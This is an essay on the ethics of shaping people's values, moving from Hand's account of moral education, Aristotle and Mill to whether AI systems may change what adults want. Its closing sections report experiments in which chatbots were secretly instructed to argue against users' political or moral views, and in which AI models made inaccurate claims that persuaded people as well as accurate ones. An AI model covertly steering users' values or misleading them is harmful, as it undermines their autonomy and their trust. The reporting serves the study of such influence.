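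The separation matters because Hand, unlike Hare, defines indoctrination by its result, not the teacher's aim. Indoctrination leaves people with beliefs that don't rest on evidence and argument, and that evidence then has little power to change. Feelings and habits are not beliefs, so on this view Anna's father could not have indoctrinated her merely by cultivating them. But Hand still limits which feelings he may cultivate. In *Defining morality, applying standards and shaping attitudes* (2020), he repeats his rule that adults should bring children to subscribe only to standards with a sound justification, and should give them that justification as soon as they can grasp it. Where the arguments about a standard are inconclusive, as he thinks they are with eating meat, adults should neither encourage nor discourage it.

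Sprod (2020), in *Direction in a community of ethical inquiry*, doubts that feelings and beliefs can be separated so neatly. He thinks attitudes involve beliefs in action, and notes that Hand's distinction seems to clear anyone who moulds children entirely through shared practices. If Anna is ashamed of taking a toy, she presumably believes, however dimly, that she has done something wrong. Clayton and Stevens, in *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, ask why adults may shape children's feelings without giving reasons, on the grounds that this helps people live together, but may not shape their beliefs in the same way. Thomas Hobbes, who argued for morality on similar grounds, let the sovereign decide which doctrines people could hear.

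Hand replies in *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards* (2019) that indoctrination harms children by impeding their ability to think, and so breaks one of the standards on his own list. This is a good answer to Clayton and Stevens, but it makes Sprod's objection harder to dismiss, because a feeling can also stop a child from thinking. If shame kept Anna from asking whether the rules of property were fair, it would harm her in the same way, even though shame is not a belief. Hand's rule about giving reasons early protects her better than his distinction between beliefs and feelings does.

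Other critics ask whether the need to live together can justify enough of morality. John Tillson suggested that a society could keep slaves, or abuse outsiders, and remain peaceful and productive. In *In defence of rational moral education* (2019), Hand calls this counterfactual, because no group can safely ignore another's anger indefinitely and because people do sometimes feel sympathy. D'Olimpio, in *Moral Education within the social contract*, had questioned whether people are roughly equal, and Hand answers that equality here means only that nobody is safe from everyone else. But Charleston kept slaves for generations. Hand could say that it did so only by constant violence, which is hardly peace. Still, a white child there could have found the argument for honesty among white people convincing and seen nothing in it that applied to anyone else.

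Clayton and Stevens raise the same worry about people who will live centuries from now, who cannot help or harm anyone alive today. Hand answers that the climate crisis already threatens us and our children, but he admits that a standard benefiting only people in the distant future would need a different argument.

John White imagined a pupil who sees that society would collapse if everyone stole, but also that it will survive if she takes some sweets from the newsagent. Hand replies that his own argument is a reason for having a standard against stealing, and that in the shop her habits and her dread of shame should hold her back. If she wonders whether just to pretend to be honest, he answers that pretending is hard work, since the people close to us can partly see what we are like. He adds that she would have to ignore the harm she did to others, which most people would find hard because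 they have some sympathy.

Aldridge (2019), in *The Moral Contract, Sympathy and Becoming Human*, says that fourteen-year-olds often raise the pupil's objection in class. He also notes that adults everywhere cultivate children's sympathy, and that Hand never considers how much of it adults produce. Hand answers that sympathy was one of his premises from the start, and that he fully supports schools increasing it. But if upbringing helps to produce the sympathy that makes his argument persuasive, some of the circularity in later endorsement returns. The circularity is milder, because nearly everyone also wants to be safe, however they were raised.

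Suppose that Hand's list is nevertheless correct. A neighbour who thinks Anna's father is too soft takes her aside every afternoon, rewards her for telling the truth and scolds her for lying. He explains why honesty matters, but he tells nobody what he is doing. He is teaching a sound standard by methods Hand approves, yet her father would rightly be furious. Being right about honesty does not give the neighbour the authority to bring Anna up, and because he acts in secret, nobody could notice if he started teaching her something else.

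### Six conditions

The bad cases suggest what a justified case has to include:

| Condition | Something it rules out |
|---|---|
| The person cannot yet assess reasons on the matter | Silencing a ten-year-old's sensible question with a frown |
| Leaving the person alone would not leave them unshaped | Drilling a child in opinions about inheritance tax |
| The shaper can defend the content to other people | Raising a thief in a town where thieves prosper |
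| The shaping builds up the person's power to revise it | Raising a son to dread life beyond the farm |
| The shaper's control ends | Choosing a grown daughter's friends for her |
| Someone can hold the shaper to account | The neighbour's secret lessons in honesty |

Hand would not accept the first condition as it stands. He wants reward, punishment and example to continue alongside reasons, in schools as well as at home, because understanding why stealing is wrong does not make anyone honest. It seems fair for adults to keep training a child who has begun to reason, provided they also answer her questions. But the training needs more justification as she gets older. John Stuart Mill drew a single line at maturity, whereas the evidence on young children suggests they become able to assess reasons on different matters at different ages.

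Hardly anyone denies the second condition, and Galston and Lopez both treat it as a plain fact about families and schools. They could still disagree with others about how many lessons it covers.

The third condition is the most disputed. Hand sets the bar very high, requiring an argument that leaves no room for reasonable disagreement. Clayton and Stevens doubt that his own argument meets this requirement, given how many leading moral philosophers reject the tradition it belongs to. Hand replies that disagreement counts only when the evidence and arguments permit it, since clever people can be mistaken. Sprod doubts that moral standards can be sorted neatly into justified, controversial and unjustified ones. Galston would set the bar much lower for parents, who he thinks should be free to raise children in a faith that gives their lives meaning. A lower bar seems reasonable if parents must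 defend what they do with a belief but need not prove the belief itself. A Catholic father need not convince his neighbours that God exists before taking his daughter to Mass, but he could not defend teaching her to shun their children.

Lopez disputes the fourth condition. He thinks closed futures can have value, and that the harm indoctrination does depends on how it fits the values a person already has. Clayton and Stevens add that people who defer to convention may cooperate just as well as people who question it, so a parent who cared only about social peace would have little reason to encourage questions. Merry accepts a weak form of the condition, asking only that moral instruction lead to some reflection. He thinks people can become autonomous even after a great deal of moral instruction. Anyone who wants moral education to produce people who judge for themselves has to accept at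 least this weak form.

Aristotle would have rejected the fifth condition, since he thought adults also need laws to keep them in good habits. Control may also outlast the upbringing in less formal ways. Merry mentions a grown woman who is autonomous everywhere except in her elderly parent's home.

People who accept the last condition often disagree about who should do the checking. Burger feared that the state would only replace the parents' influence with its own. Galston would let the government require schooling and regulate its basic features, but not force every child into a public school. Even well-meaning parents need some outside check. Sam's mother didn't know that she looked hurt whenever he disagreed with her, and a teacher or a grandmother could have told her.

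## Do adults ever need shaping before they can judge it?

Adults are sometimes in a child's position about one part of life. Anna's uncle Martin is forty-six and drinks every evening. He knows that this is damaging his health and that he may lose his job over it, but he can't imagine what would be good about an evening without a drink, and he probably won't be able to until he has had many sober evenings. So Martin, like Anna at two, may need practice before he can judge. Unlike Anna, he can understand an offer of help and accept or refuse it.

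### Aristotle's laws for grown-ups

In the last chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the right nurture in youth is not enough, because people must keep practising good habits as adults. He concludes that cities need laws for this too, and more or less for "the whole of life".

Aristotle thinks most adults behave well mainly from fear, so he doubts that a father's commands can compel them. He thinks laws can, and that people resent them less. If Anna's father pours his brother Martin's whisky down the sink, Martin will be furious, even if he knows his brother is right. If every bar in town has to close at ten, he will grumble and go home. Aristotle grants that private guidance has the advantage of suiting the individual, just as a boxing coach does not teach every pupil the same style. But he thinks public care is best, and complains that almost every city except Sparta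 neglects it.

*Does Aristotle believe that habituation is only for children?* (Sanderse, 2018) argues that philosophers who, like Peters, limit habituation to the early stages misread Aristotle. He says twice in the same chapter that adults need it too. Sanderse thinks adults who care about virtue can habituate themselves by trying to act well, thinking about what went wrong and adjusting the next attempt. Adults who do not care about virtue need laws. At first they obey because they fear the penalty, but like the learners in Curzer's account they may internalise the penalty, and then they can start to work on their own characters.

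Most people fall somewhere between these groups, so their habituation is partly their own work and partly other people's. Martin, for example, cares about being reliable, and about once a month he resolves to drink less.

Sanderse is convincing about what Aristotle wrote, but the chapter may not be the best source for a considered theory of upbringing. Pires de Oliveira (2021), in *Aristotle's Different Approaches to Habituation*, points out that it leads into the *Politics* and recommends treating its claims with caution. Aristotle was about to begin a course on legislation, so he had some reason to stress what only laws can do.

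### Can an adult undo a bad upbringing?

Laws that reinforce good habits are of limited use to adults who never formed them. Aristotle doubted that argument could remove long-standing traits, and many readers conclude that he thought people with a bad upbringing could not become good later.

Kristjánsson's *Undoing bad upbringing through contemplation* (2014) argues that adults can undo the effects of a bad upbringing through contemplation, the activity Aristotle ranked highest in a human life. Fuentes (2017), reviewing Kristjánsson's 2015 book *Aristotelian Character Education*, explains that on this account people reform through contact with virtuous models and by reflecting on the aims of human life and how far their own lives fall short of them. They do not first have to acquire good habits and then practical wisdom.

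This reverses the usual order, because reason comes first and new habits follow. But according to Sanderse, Kristjánsson admitted that the route is "elitist", since it requires a great deal of intelligence. It also seems to require the right company. In a later chapter, *Epiphanic Moral Conversions*, Kristjánsson says that contemplation offers some reprieve to intelligent people who are "blessed with good friends". Good friends supply arguments, but their example also influences us non-rationally, by making some ways of living look attractive and others rather sad. Martin could think hard about the purpose of life for a year, alone and still drinking, and change very little.

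Scholars also disagree about whether Aristotle thought people could begin their own reform. In *Sobre la reformación del carácter en la obra de Aristóteles*, Ramos-Umaña argues that he thought they could not. On this reading, someone with a settled character can neither want nor perform the acts that would produce the opposite character, so another person has to intervene. Others think Aristotle allowed that bad people might become motivated to reform themselves, though not through persuasion or punishment. Martin's case is easier than the ones in dispute because he isn't vicious and, on some mornings, already wants to be different.

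In *Formation Fast and Slow*, Kristjánsson (2024) says he thinks sudden moral change is real, though Aristotle did not allow for it. He says some teachers can trigger such a change in a student who badly needs one. But a spontaneous revelation is hard to plan, and pushing a student out of a comfortable way of life risks trauma. He compares the teacher to a psychiatrist deciding whether to treat a depressed patient with psychedelic drugs, and is inclined to say that a doctor who has seen the drugs work should go ahead.

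He warns that the comparison works only up to a point, and it seems weakest on consent. The patient can agree to the drug after hearing the risks, but a student cannot agree to a revelation that a teacher has arranged in secret. Kristjánsson does recognise that a duty to change other people radically would be much more demanding than a duty to change ourselves.

### Mill's line

Aristotle was willing to use the law to make adults better people, but John Stuart Mill was not. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may compel people only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. He limited this principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties". Children need others to look after them, so adults may protect them from their own actions.

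Mill's line depends on adults being able to improve through conviction or persuasion, not on their being wise. He knew that many adults make a mess of their lives, but he thought anyone who can respond to reasons is entitled to reasons instead of force. Martin's brother may therefore argue with Martin, plead with him and press unasked advice on him, but the decision is Martin's. Mill thought drunkenness was not ordinarily a matter for the law, though he would have allowed a special restriction on a man once convicted of violence while drunk.

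Mill also relied on upbringing more than his reputation suggests. He pointed out that society has the whole of childhood to make people capable of rational conduct, and said that if it lets many grow up as "mere children", it has itself to blame. So the freedom he claimed for adults depends on others having shaped them successfully before they could agree to the shaping.

Adults, like children, may be able to respond to reasons about some things and not others. Martin fills in his tax return sensibly and gives his brother good advice about a mortgage, but late at night, with the bottle half full, he cannot weigh the reasons against another drink. A fixed age of adulthood does not account for this, but it is still a useful rule. A finer one would need somebody to decide which adults are mature and on which subjects, and Mill himself showed how badly such judgments can go.

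Mill extended his exemption from children to "backward" societies, where "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", or legally under age. He considered despotism a legitimate way to govern such people if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Mill says that he exempts them for the same reason as children, but Lee's (2003) account of the passage in *Anti-Paternalism* brings out two reasons. Children need others to take care of them, whereas such societies face great difficulties in the early stages of progress. The second reason doesn't depend on whether any particular adult can follow an argument, as Indian merchants, judges and scholars in Mill's day plainly could.

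A review in the British magazine Standpoint notes that the East India Company, where Mill worked, ran the despotic government of India. So he was judging the maturity of people his employer ruled. They also had no good way to prove him wrong, because a ruler who regards his subjects as children can take their protests for tantrums, and people living under despotism get little chance to show how they would govern themselves.

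It may still be fair to say that an adult can't judge something, but this suggests being suspicious when the people saying so stand to gain, or when they say it about a whole kind of person and every subject at once. Martin and his doctor can check whether he thinks straight about whisky after nine, but they can't check a claim as broad as "drinkers are like children".

### Learning to love music

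In *Aspiration* (2018), the American philosopher Agnes Callard discusses adults who set out to be changed, a case that neither Aristotle's laws nor Mill's line covers. Her best-known example is someone who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music, which bores her at the moment. She would not need the class if she already valued the music as music lovers do, but it is hard to see why she would enrol if she saw no value in it at all.

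Callard answers that the learner acts on a "proleptic", or anticipatory, reason, which stands in for the full reason she cannot have yet. Part of it comes from what she cares about now. She may want the teacher to think well of her, or promise herself chocolate if she stays awake until the end of the symphony. The rest is a vague idea of the value she is trying to reach. She knows that chocolate is not a good enough reason to listen to Brahms. If she finished the course with a high mark but still heard only noise, she would feel that it had failed, which shows that she wanted more than the mark.

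A child who shares biscuits to please her father is similar in some ways, but the music student knows that her motive is a stopgap and uses it deliberately. That difference may matter for a problem Makin raises about practice. He says that people will not learn chess by moving the pieces to impress their teacher, and that a sullen parent who merely follows the book will not become a good one. At some stage learners have to make their own decisions. Callard's student may also want to impress her teacher, but she uses that wish to keep herself listening.

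An obvious objection is that she cannot know what she is choosing. The American philosopher L. A. Paul made this argument in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul says that some experiences teach us something we could not learn any other way and also change what we care about. She imagines having the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that you cannot understand until you try, but they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul thinks that becoming a parent is a real choice of this sort, and that nobody can make it rationally in the ordinary way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for them. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of coming to love Brahms. Listening to him has changed the tastes of the enthusiasts who recommend him.

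Callard replies that Paul puts too much weight on a single moment of choice. People mostly change their values gradually, and they learn something about the new value as they do. In the third week, the student notices a tune returning in a different key and is pleased with herself. This is a small part of what music lovers enjoy, and it gives her a slightly better reason to come to the fourth class.

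Callard's reply seems right about music. It is less helpful about a vampire's bite, and perhaps about having children, although people can learn a good deal about parenthood beforehand by looking after other people's children. But people also join cults by small steps, and each step may seem more rewarding than the last. Moving gradually protects learners only if they keep some other standard for judging the process.

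### Martin goes to a meeting

The clearest differences between a child and an adult learner show up in a comparison of Anna, learning about other people's things, with Callard's student:

| | Anna at two | The music student |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | Her father | She does |
| Can she stop? | No | Yes, though she may lose the fee |
| What else can she judge it by? | Very little | Her work, her friendships, other things she enjoys |
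| Who chooses the guide? | Nobody asks her | She does |

Martin's case is harder to classify. In March his employer gives him a final warning, and his brother drives him to an alcohol recovery programme. It works roughly like Alcoholics Anonymous. Members meet often and talk about their drinking, and a newcomer can ask someone who has been sober longer to guide him. Martin asks Ruth, who has not had a drink for nine years. She tells him to come every evening for three months, keep no alcohol in the house and ring her before he has a drink. When he asks what he should do with his evenings, she says he will find out.

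Martin may not have started this himself, since he went because he was afraid of losing his job and tired of his brother's nagging. Callard's account still fits him quite well, because he already cares about these things and vaguely senses that the people in the room are better off than he is. If a judge had ordered him to attend after a fight, the programme would have been closer to Aristotle's laws. He might still have come to want it for himself, but nobody could have called it his project at the start.

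He can walk out whenever he likes, and on the fifth evening he wants to. Ruth tells him not to trust what he thinks when he is craving a drink. This is sound advice, but rather dangerous, because a group could use it to dismiss any objection. If Martin says on a Sunday morning, sober and rested, that he dislikes the prayers or wonders where the money goes, he deserves an answer. He could sensibly promise to wait until the next day before leaving. He would be using his judgement when it is clear to guard against leaving because of a craving. But he should not give up the right to leave. Mill thought that an agreement to become a slave should have no force, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free".

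Martin's greatest advantage over Anna is the other values he has formed over forty-six years. He is fond of his niece, takes pride in his work as an electrician and has always thought of himself as honest. These values did not come from the programme, so he can use them to judge it. After six months he can ask whether he is lying less, whether his wiring has improved and whether Anna is pleased to see him. At two, Anna had almost no other values by which to judge what her father taught her. Some of Martin's values have suffered too, since he has spent years lying about how much he drinks and may have got used to it. He could also lose his advantage if the group persuaded him to drop his brother, his job and every friend who was not a member, because he would have less and less outside the group to judge it by.

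He chose Ruth, but choosing a good guide takes judgement, and he lacks judgement about drink. A man in his position might well pick the member who seemed most likely to let him off. It helps that he can ask other people about her, including his doctor, and can find another guide if she turns out to be a bully, whereas Anna could not have replaced her father.

These differences also make Martin's gratitude more informative than a child's. If he thanks Ruth a year later, he can remember how he lived before and compare the two ways of living. His thanks still wouldn't be conclusive, because people who have given up a great deal for something don't like to admit that it was a mistake.

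Suppose instead that Anna's father secretly waters down Martin's whisky a little more each week and pays the drinking friends to stay away. By autumn Martin hardly drinks and feels much better. The result might be as good as Ruth's. In March, Martin could no more appreciate sobriety than Callard's student could appreciate Brahms, but he could have understood the plan and might even have agreed to it. An adult who cannot yet judge a value can usually judge an offer to help him acquire it, so other people can ask him first. If Martin is too drunk to understand the question, his brother can take the car keys and ask him in the morning.

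## Can AI systems change what adults value?

AI systems can change adults' opinions, and in one small experiment a chatbot also changed how wrong people thought certain acts were. The evidence that AI systems change what adults want from their lives is much weaker. Most experiments test a single conversation in which the AI has instructions to argue for one side, and most of the effect on opinions fades within months.

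Suppose Martin, a year into his recovery, talks to a chatbot most evenings. If it persuades him that the government should cap rents, it has changed an opinion. If it persuades him that his employer did nothing wrong in threatening to sack him, it has changed a moral judgement. If he comes to care more about money and less about his niece, his goals have changed. He could change his mind about rents without changing his goals, because he may always have cared about tenants and only now believe that a cap would help them.

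### Arguing about policy

One large test of whether AI can change people's opinions comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation of about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Some talked to an AI told to persuade them by supplying information, and others to a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody learned whether their partner was human. Across the whole project, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

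The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
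| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI provided. It sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters produced 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. These conversations appear to have been persuasion. Facts made a difference in *Just the Facts* (2026), where AI conversations lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points when the AI could offer facts but was not told to persuade, and by only 3.8 points when it could not use facts.

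But an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation in the British experiments, and nobody can check that many in a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell when the AI was making things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models raised belief as well as lowering it, and the people they misled ended up trusting AI more than the others did. Later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the models to be accurate greatly weakened it. So an AI can influence people with apparent reasons that they cannot assess at the time.

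People may also put up less resistance to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people apparently see no point in arguing with something whose position they think is fixed.

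Most of the effect fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month, which fits a steady decline.

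The influence on behavior faded too. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more. When the researchers offered them another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

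### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot that someone uses every day could influence them in a different way, by nudging them in the same direction a little at a time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

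Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that experiments in which people have to sit through an argument probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through one.

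This is good evidence against the idea that a hidden slant steadily accumulates, at least for policy. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models shifted people's opinions when instructed to argue a side but had no detectable effect in ordinary informational conversation. In November 2026, Tadepalli argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in experiments have not shown up in real political life.

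The result may not carry over to personal matters. Most people probably don't mention economic policy to a chatbot often, so the covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue. Martin might bring up his brother, his job or his drinking every evening. He has also held views about taxes for years, but may be unsure whether to forgive his brother for nagging him. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* suggests that AI conversations lower people's confidence in their beliefs more easily than they raise it. The conversations made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but attempts to make them more confident failed.

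### How wrong is it to promote a relative?

Moral judgements are closer to values than policy opinions are, but the most direct experiment on them is small. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people in Hong Kong (average age 23). Each rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job, on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each of four events, participants discussed it with a chatbot for five minutes. After each of the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

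The chatbot had secret instructions that depended on the participant's first rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to make the participant more lenient, for instance by asking about the pressures on the manager. If it was below 5, the chatbot tried to make them stricter, and if it was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. Participants rated the event again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated it once more about two weeks later.

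| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot urged strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot urged leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People moved about 1.25 points towards strictness and half a point towards leniency. According to the paper's abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks, but the last two ratings did not differ reliably in either direction.

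If someone rates an event at 8 because she is in a bad mood, she will probably rate it lower next time, whether or not she has talked to a chatbot. This effect, called regression to the mean, would push high ratings down and low ratings up, just as the chatbot was trying to do. Teng and colleagues checked for it by splitting the events that people had not discussed into those with high and low first ratings. Ratings in neither group changed over the few minutes of the experiment, so regression does not explain the immediate change.

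The check gives weaker support for an effect lasting two weeks. By then, ratings of the events that nobody had discussed had also changed, with high ratings falling and low ratings rising slightly. Ratings of the discussed events stayed about where they were after the chatbot conversations, and the researchers conclude that the chatbot's influence lasted. But since ratings were drifting towards the middle anyway, the chatbot explains less of the remaining difference.

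The experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the other side. Someone who rates the manager's conduct at 8 might well lower the rating to 7 after discussing it for five minutes with a fair-minded friend. The chatbot always argued against the participant's first reaction, and the comparison conversations were about topics such as pets, so a balanced discussion might have produced the same pattern. A better comparison would have the chatbot sometimes push people further in the direction they already leaned.

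We also don't know that participants were unaware of the influence. The researchers inferred that they were unaware because they found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But a participant could easily notice that the chatbot kept defending the manager and still like it.

The title refers to moral values, but participants rated specific acts, which the researchers chose because people found them only moderately wrong. A student who becomes more lenient towards the manager may care as much about fairness as before but have learned something about how people get into such situations. The chatbot was not instructed to change participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, and those views did not shift consistently. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a short conversation can change a moral judgement, but weak evidence that it changes a person's values.

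### What people ask Claude to decide

In these experiments, someone chose which way to push people's views. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude during one week of December 2025. Claude is an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations. In a validation test, over 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

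The researchers looked for three ways a conversation with Claude might lead people away from the truth or from their own values. Claude might confirm a user's false beliefs, which the researchers call reality distortion. A user might let Claude make moral judgements for them, which risks value judgement distortion, or let it make decisions or write personal messages, which risks action distortion.

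The guidelines had to distinguish moral learning from harmful reliance on an AI's moral verdicts. If a user asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship, and Claude asks what worries him and he works out his own answer, the guidelines class the conversation as harmless. They do the same when a user states her own judgement of a colleague and Claude offers some sympathy. The severity rating rises when a user keeps asking for verdicts and accepting them. A conversation in which a user asks more than 40 times whether she is a good person would get the most severe rating.

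The distinction therefore depends on who does the judging, much as autonomy does, and not on whether the user's values changed or improved. Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to someone is not a problem in itself, and give the example of children deferring to their parents. But they think each person has to discover values for themselves, which is harder to apply to someone like Martin, who lost sight of some of his values while he was drinking and needed Ruth's help to recover them.

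Severe cases were rare in percentage terms:

| Pattern | Conversations with a severe risk | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Action distortion | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one pattern, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. When people handed over moral judgements to the AI, they nearly always asked for the verdict, often on a partner's character, and seldom disagreed with it.

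The "none detected" for value judgements is weak evidence that no one's values were distorted. The method could detect a distorted value only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret at having taken Claude's view. People who don't notice that their values have changed won't express that regret. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the researchers found some cases, and users rated those conversations less favourably than average. But users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk and no signs of harm more favourably than average, so approval at the time is a poor guide, as a child's gratitude is.

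### Goals and habits

None of the experiments on opinions or moral judgements measured whether people's goals, habits or plans had changed, and Sharma's team could see only one conversation at a time. The team mentions two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, but reports only that neither found lasting benefits to well-being. According to the title of the Luettgau paper, people readily follow an AI's personal advice.

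Aristotle would not have expected arguments alone to change people's characters, and the persuasion experiments hardly ask anyone to practise anything. But a chatbot could set someone a routine like the one Ruth gave Martin. Some of Claude's users already let it write their messages to partners and relatives. A few later regretted sending them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Someone who let a chatbot write their messages for years might get used to dealing with people in a way that was never quite their own, though that is a guess.

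There is strong evidence that an AI system can deliberately shift what adults think about a particular question, and that a little of that shift can last for months. The evidence also gives some reason to doubt that covert influence builds up on political questions. But it barely addresses whether Martin's chatbot, by always treating overtime as the sensible choice, could gradually change how much he cares about work and family. He might never form an opinion about overtime that a questionnaire could detect, and no single evening's conversation would look odd. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they want from their lives, give them assistants that lean in different directions, and come back a year later to ask again and see how they spend their weekends.

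## Could AI shaping of adults' goals be justified in the same way?

An AI system could be right to help an adult find new goals, but the comparison with upbringing does little to justify it. Anna's father had to start shaping her before he could ask for her consent, but it is nearly always possible to ask an adult. Still, the case for letting AI systems guide adults is stronger than it first looks, and some adults are more like beginners than others.

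Elena is fifty-three and translated contracts and court papers for twenty-six years. Her clients have switched to machine translation, and she doesn't expect them back. She has enough money to live on, but she has no idea what to do with her days. Her AI assistant sorts her email, manages her calendar and chats with her most evenings.

### The case for letting it shape her

Any assistant will change Elena somewhat. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of hoping to prevent it. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants to goals, identity and values, and say that people partly build them through what they do and the tools they use. Even the wording of a question can change what people say they prefer. Kahneman and Tversky found that people liked a medical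 treatment better when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, though the odds were the same.

If Elena's assistant begins each morning with job adverts, she will probably go on thinking of herself as a translator without work, but she may not if it begins with evening classes. The assistant has to list something first. Kanwal and Tran add that many institutions shape people's desires on purpose, citing Aristotle's habituation and addiction treatment among their examples.

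Elena is also a beginner. For twenty-six years, deadlines determined what mattered each day, so she has had little practice deciding that for herself. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that most accounts of AI assistance assume a person already has a goal or life plan for the assistant to advance. In the largest decisions, that goal may still be forming, so Elena may have no answer when the assistant asks what she would like to do.

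Finally, Elena's assistant may come to understand what is good for her better than she does. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's underlying motivations from their behaviour. The assistant might find that Elena sleeps better after helping her neighbour's son with his English homework, a connection she has never made.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare such a system to a doctor or lawyer, hired for superior judgement and not just to carry out instructions. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also mention a parent who does not give in to every request for sweets.

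These points make Elena look rather like Anna at two. Something will shape her anyway, she cannot yet judge the goals she might acquire, and her guide knows more than she does.

### Does a wide gap in ability matter?

A wide gap in reasoning ability does not by itself justify shaping another person's goals. A brilliant economist has no right to choose his plumber's hobbies, and a very capable AI would have no right to choose Elena's goals, even though the gap between them might one day be wider than the gap between Anna and her father. Anna's father was justified in shaping her values because she could not assess reasons about property at all, and could not have understood an offer to teach her. Elena can understand an offer of help and turn it down, which puts her on the adult side of Mill's line, however much better other people or machines can reason.

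A defender of AI guidance could answer that Elena might be unable to evaluate the reasons in this case. Suppose the assistant predicts, from the records of a hundred thousand similar people, that she would thrive as a hospice volunteer, but cannot give her an explanation she could follow. Patients cannot follow the statistics behind most drugs either, and doctors still ask for their consent. Elena could likewise judge whether to trust the assistant by looking at its record, asking her sister, or volunteering for a month.

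A wide gap between the AI's abilities and Elena's also weakens these checks. Teng and colleagues found that a chatbot could move people's moral judgements in either direction, and a more capable system would presumably be better at winning undeserved trust. So the wider the gap, the more Elena needs protection from the AI, even if its advice also improves.

### Does necessity hold when someone can ask?

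Kanwal and Tran show that some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every influence. A cereal company could make the same argument about shaping children's tastes. Elena's morning list must have some order, but the assistant doesn't have to choose the one most likely to turn her into a choir singer. It can ask her which order she prefers, which will also influence her a little, but in a way she can see.

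Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer users at least one optional mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. The user could choose a concierge, which carries out requests, a collaborator, which thinks with her, or a coach, which challenges her. The coach would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and she could overrule it. Sensible parents don't give a young child the final say on what she eats, so the proposal has little in common with the parent in their comparison. It is closer to the mentors and therapists they also mention, whom people choose for themselves.

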